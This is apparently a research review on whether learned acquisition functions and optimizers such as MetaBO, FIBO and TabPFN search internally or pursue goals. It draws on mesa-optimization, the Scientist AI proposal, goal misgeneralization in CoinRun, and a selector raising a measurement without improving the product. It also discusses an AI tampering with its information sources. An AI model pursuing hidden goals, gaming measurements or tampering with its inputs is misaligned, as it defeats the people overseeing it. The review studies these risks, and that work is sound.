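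*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) had TabPFN predict z = a·b + c and found that probes could recover the product a·b from its middle layers, before the final answer. TabPFN therefore seems to calculate in stages, in the right order. Probes for the formula's coefficients worked within one data set but failed on others, so the network doesn't appear to store them in a fixed form. The study gives no evidence that TabPFN also searches, meaning that it tries several answers and keeps the best.

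### What counts as a search

The GP's prediction is a test case for the definition. With noisy data, the predicted mean is the function that minimizes a combination of squared error and roughness, but software computes it directly from a formula with a matrix inverse, without comparing functions. One step of gradient descent from a fixed starting point is also a fixed formula, and the one-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues never calculates the error it reduces. The researchers describe the network in terms of an objective, but it is debatable whether the network represents that objective. A deep network that improves its answer layer by layer is more plausibly searching, although there is no specific layer where calculation becomes search.

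In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that his paper chose a mechanistic definition. He mentioned an alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. A MetaBO run fits that description whatever happens inside its network. Critics of the mechanistic definition say it is unclear what internal search would mean in a network shaped by gradient descent.

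Some later writers have also changed the term's meaning. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as learned models pursuing objectives that diverge from their training goals. Under that description, a network that searched for exactly what its training rewarded wouldn't count. Hubinger and colleagues would count it, and would call it robustly aligned if its objective kept agreeing with the base objective on new tasks. Under the later usage, anyone who shows that a black-box optimizer searches internally would still have to show that its objective diverges from its training goal before calling it a mesa-optimizer.

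### Telling a search from a heuristic

The rival account is that a network such as FIBO's maps patterns in the data directly to good inputs. Training would have strengthened whatever mappings lowered the loss, and the network would not compare options at run time. Performance on unfamiliar functions can't show which account is right, because a network that searched using a wrong internal model of the function would also fail there, and a smooth heuristic might do well.

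Studies of game-playing networks have gone further by changing the internal state. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes two of them. In Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, researchers could read the best moves up to three half-moves ahead from the network's internal state. In an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers found representations of the sequence of box moves that would solve it. The paper calls these results task-specific and limited to a fixed horizon. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues the chess work by replacing parts of the internal state to see which squares affect the chosen move, and by removing attention units to see which ones are responsible for looking ahead.

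*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that changing the Sokoban agent's internal representations in puzzles with a shortcut made it form a worse plan and carry it out. In another set of puzzles, the paper tests whether such changes can make the agent act optimally where it otherwise wouldn't. Changing the representations gives stronger evidence than probing them, because a probe can read information that the network never uses.

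The same method could be applied to a network that outputs the next input directly. Suppose that the data leave two promising regions, one around 0.8 and one around 0.2, and the network proposes 0.8. An experiment could have three steps:

1. Train probes to read the value that the network predicts in each region, including the one it doesn't propose. Repeat this on an untrained network as a control.
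2. Suppose the probes read 1.4 at 0.8 and 1.2 at 0.2. Raise the internal value for 0.2 in small steps, leaving the data unchanged, and record the proposals.
3. Look for an internal change that makes the network propose the region with the lowest predicted value while the probes still read the same values.

If the network compares options, its proposal should jump from 0.8 to 0.2 when the altered value passes 1.4. If it uses a direct mapping, the probes might find no value for the region it passed over, or changing that value might have no effect. A jump between two regions would show only a comparison, so the test would need many regions, including some where the maximum seldom lay in training. Evidence of search alone wouldn't establish that the network represents an objective separately, but a change that reversed its preferences without changing its predictions would be evidence that it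 does.

Researchers could first test the method on a network known to contain a search, such as TreeQN, a game-playing network that Hubinger and colleagues cite because its designers built in a tree search. If the method missed that search, a negative result on FIBO would be weak evidence that FIBO does not search. No published study seems to have tried such an experiment on a network trained for black-box optimization.

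## Whether a learned selection rule has goals

A selection rule can have a goal without searching internally, because training can shape it toward an outcome without teaching it to compare options. This matters to researchers who want AI systems that predict without pursuing goals of their own, because something still has to choose the experiments if such a system is to help with science.

### How a system without goals would choose experiments

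In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, each with a probability, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is. They argue that an AI system can be dangerous in the way that agents are only if it has intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to it) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and is designed not to be goal-directed.

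For choosing experiments, the paper draws on Bayesian experimental design and Bayesian optimization. It values an experiment by its information gain about the theories. There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose them:

1. The program draws an experiment from the current version of the proposing network, with some extra exploration.
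2. It draws a relevant theory according to the theory's probability, then draws a result that this theory predicts.
3. It computes log [p(result | theory) / p(result)], and a second network learns to predict this number from the experiment alone.
4. The proposing network trains on the second network's estimates, so that it proposes an experiment more often the more information the experiment promises.

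Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives success a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. In another experiment, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected information gain, which is the average of the number in step 3, is 0.37 for the first experiment and 0.02 for the second. If these were the only options and the network sampled in proportion to information gain, it would propose the first experiment 95% of the time. Another instance of Scientist AI would screen the proposed experiment for danger before people ran or simulated it.

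The proposal therefore includes a learned selection rule, much like the α-PFN, which also learns to estimate information gain from simulated results. Bengio and colleagues object to training on real-world outcomes, but this rule's reward comes from the system's own theories. They still worry that a system designing real experiments might tamper with its sources of information. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the system's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

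Later work by the same group emphasizes training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what happens after someone uses the system's predictions. Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the reason for this requirement with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then makes the prediction come true by throwing the game. Any agency that the wider system needs goes into separate code that people can audit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do not claim to make that code safe, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research.

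### What counts as having a goal

Under the 2025 definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but a classifier that artificially gives one class double weight does.

Under this definition, we can test an acquisition function by reversing the sign of every result and prediction and checking whether its choices change. A rule that always tests the highest predicted mean picks candidate A (1.1) over candidate B (0.8). After the reversal, the means are −1.1 and −0.8, and it picks B. A rule that always tests the highest standard deviation picks B both times. These choices suggest that the first rule prefers high results and that the second has no preference among results, although it does favor learning over not learning. Expected improvement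 (EI) also prefers high results, because it counts only results above the best so far.

Kenton and colleagues, in the 2022 paper *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A falling rock affects what it hits, but it would fall the same way if the effects were different. The answer can depend on whether the test includes the process that made the system. A thermostat with reversed wiring heats a hot room until someone fixes it, while the engineer who designed it would have wired it differently for a different heater. A learned rule can likewise adapt in two ways:

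- **During a run:** the rule's weights stay fixed, but it chooses differently when it receives information that its choices now lead to different results.
- **Through retraining:** the rule chooses differently only after a new round of training on the changed tasks.

Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it tends to pick what a given goal favors than by assuming that it picks at random. Suppose a rule repeatedly chooses between two candidates that always differ in value by the same amount. A rule that always picks the better one scores log 2, or 0.69, one that picks it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and random choice scores 0. The measure needs no access to the weights, but someone has to propose the goal to test, and the score applies only to the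 tasks tested.

LawZero uses a much weaker notion, under which a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence its outputs in any way. By that standard, every rule that uses earlier results to choose the next input "cares" about those results, whether the rule is hand-designed or learned.

### The argument that learning brings goals back

The argument combines the concerns of these papers. Training on final results favors rules that seek outcomes, and nobody can read the rules that training produces. On unfamiliar tasks, the rules may pursue something other than what training rewarded. A laboratory that adds a learned selector to a purely predictive model would therefore reintroduce a hidden goal.

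#### Training on results

EI also maximizes an objective, so it has a goal without any training. The optimization loop feeds each result into the next choice. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe this step, returning a system's outputs and new observations to it as input, as a way to turn Scientist AI into an agent. Even without a learned rule, Bayesian optimization as a whole does more than predict. Learning can change where the goal is stored, since EI's objective is in a formula while MetaBO's is implicit in its weights.

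Some learned rules, such as IQS-BO and FIBO, are trained on labeled examples and never receive a reward for results. IQS-BO's single-query training therefore seems nearly consequence-invariant, while MetaBO's does not, because the network's own choices determine its rewards.

The premise fits MetaBO better. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that intention is hard to establish but leaves statistical evidence when a system reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behavior would almost never reach. On Rhino-2, two random queries have about a 4% chance of landing within 0.01 of the narrow peak, while MetaBO's trained rule gets there on its second query. That is good evidence that some process aimed at the peak, though the aiming could have happened entirely during training.

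Their safety theorem also shows what training on results gives up. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The paper argues that C should be small because no training signal favors the dangerous predictors, but it does not measure C for a real system.

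Reinforcement learning on regret favors networks that achieve low regret. Very few randomly initialized networks would find Rhino-2's peak in two queries, and MetaBO's training greatly increases the share that do, as intended. This does not make MetaBO likely to be dangerous, because low regret is usually what the user wants. But the argument for a small C does not apply to harmful behavior that also lowers regret.

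Training on results can also affect the predictive half of the system. Iwata's method, for example, keeps EI but trains the Gaussian process (GP) kernel on regret. By inference, such a kernel is not consequence-invariant, even though the selection rule is handwritten and readable. Someone who checked only the acquisition function would miss this.

#### Reading the rule

A rule can have a known target even when people can't read it. IQS-BO's weights are opaque, but its scores are probabilities that an auditor can check. Several of FunBO's rules are only a few lines of code, yet nobody can explain them.

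The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires every selection step outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. EI meets this requirement. IQS-BO arguably does too, since its network makes a prediction and one line of code picks the most probable winner. MetaBO's network does not, because its score is defined only by having worked in training. These three verdicts are inferences, since the paper sets the requirement for its own design.

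Opacity makes it harder to rule out that a learned selection rule has a goal, and it removes the easiest way to notice that the rule rewards the wrong thing. But opacity alone doesn't show that the rule has a goal.

#### Unfamiliar tasks

A learned system can stay competent on new tasks while pursuing something its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random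 places in some training levels made the failure less common.

No published experiment seems to show the same thing for an acquisition function. MetaBO did poorly on very light, short pendulums because it failed to find good settings, not because it skillfully pursued something else.

The closest case is the cost-rewarding rule of Yao and colleagues. In their synthetic problems, the best input always had the highest cost, just as the coin was always at the end of the level. With 300 left in the budget, an input that costs 1.0 scores 161 points more on the rule's cost term than one that costs 0.1. If the best input had a low cost, the rule would probably spend much of its budget on high-cost inputs that give poor results. This is a prediction from the formula, not a published result. People can find this problem by reading the code.

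For a network, a test would have to separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. A rule that wants the highest result but expects it in the usual place will also look there first. In CoinRun, the coin was visible on the screen, so the agent had the information it needed. A comparable test for MetaBO would offer it two candidates when the best value so far is 1.0:

- The first has a predicted mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and lies where no training function had its maximum.
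- The second has a predicted mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, and lies where the maximum usually was.

MetaBO's network receives all of these numbers. If it chose the second candidate on many tasks of this kind, even with one evaluation left, it would be favoring a location over a gain visible in its inputs. A few such choices could be errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the test should also check whether the network still searches the favored region efficiently.

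#### Choosing a point in a fixed space

A selector that sets a temperature between 60 and 100 degrees can't deceive anyone or copy itself to another computer. In the terms of the 2025 paper, it has very small affordances. The paper says that narrow AI agents might operate safely if the risk of losing control of them is small enough, and gives controlling a drug-discovery apparatus as an example of a restricted domain.

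This seems the strongest objection to treating current learned acquisition functions as a loss-of-control risk, but its force depends on the search space. An antibody optimizer such as AntBO chooses from a vast number of sequences, and some molecules are toxic. Nothing in a rule trained only on binding strength steers it away from toxic ones, and the same is true of EI. Protection has to come from the candidate set or a separate check, such as the screening that Bengio and colleagues propose.

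Even in a small search space, a selection rule may be able to raise the measurement without improving the product. For example, if the inputs include a detector's sensitivity and a higher sensitivity raises the reading, EI would increase the sensitivity as soon as the GP had learned the pattern, and so would a well-trained network. The problem is the choice of inputs and measurement, and EI's only advantage is that its formula would make the cause easier to find.

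### How the designs compare

The table lists what training rewards in each design and how far into the future that reward extends. The entry for Scientist AI describes a proposal, not a working system.

| Design | Training signal | Horizon | Readable objective | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EI | None | Next evaluation | Yes | Fixed input space |
| Multi-step lookahead | None | Remaining budget | Yes | Fixed input space |
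| IQS-BO | Which candidate is best | Next evaluation | Yes, but not the weights | Sampled candidate set |
| FIBO | Location of the maximum | Next evaluation | Yes, but not the weights | Fixed input space |
| POLAR | Immediate increase in the best value | Next evaluation | Only the reward | Candidate set |
| MetaBO | Regret at every later step, discounted | Whole run | Only the reward | Grid plus finer searches |
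| RIBBO | Recorded choices, labeled with later regret | Rest of the run | Only the label | Fixed input space |
| FunBO | Result and speed of whole runs | Whole run during the search | Code is readable, purpose often isn't | Candidate list |
| Scientist AI's experiment proposals | Information gain on simulated results | One experiment | Yes, but not the weights | Any experiment that passes screening |

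The concern about learned goals applies most directly to MetaBO, because its training rewards later results and its selection rule has no explicit definition. Scientist AI's proposing network has an objective that people can read, but it also has by far the widest range of actions, so an error in its estimates of information gain could matter more than an error in MetaBO's scores.

### Opaque rules without goals and readable rules with them

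Three cases show that whether people can read a rule is a separate question from whether the rule pursues outcomes. The conclusions about these cases are inferences from the definitions above, since no published study seems to have applied those definitions to these rules.

**A network that reproduces EI exactly.** Suppose a network with millions of weights gives the same score as EI for every possible input. A person looking at the weights would understand very little, but the network would make the same choices as EI in every run, so any test of behavior must give both the same verdict. Both favor high results and account for only the next step. If EI is harmless in a laboratory, so is this network. In practice, an auditor can compare the two on only a finite number of inputs, so the remaining risk comes from inputs that nobody checked.

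A lookahead rule with a one-line objective written by a person is more clearly goal-directed than any of the myopic networks, because it chooses each experiment for what will follow from it. In the version of Rhino-2 with a low bump, a query at 0.2 reveals the peak but returns less on average than a blind guess at it. A lookahead rule given the correct description of this family of functions still queries 0.2 when it has two evaluations left, then reaches the maximum of 1.0 with the second. With only one evaluation left, it guesses. If the experimenter changes the description to place the peak 0.05 further to the right, the rule's second query moves by 0.05 without retraining.

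MetaBO's trained network for Rhino-2 is hard to interpret, and its training rewarded it for the whole run. Its queries, first at 0.2 and then at the peak, also look like a plan. But if the peak moved 0.05 to the right, the network would presumably still make its second query at the old location, where the function would now return about −1. Nothing in its input could reveal the change beforehand. Retraining on the new functions would teach it the new location.

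MetaBO's rule therefore adapts through retraining but probably not during a run, at least until it has seen a surprising result. Training selected for low regret and produced a strategy that works for one family of functions. If the network searched efficiently for the new peak after the failed second query, that would be evidence that it pursues high results more generally. If it kept returning to the old location, the stored strategy would be the better explanation. Volpp and colleagues did not report such a test.
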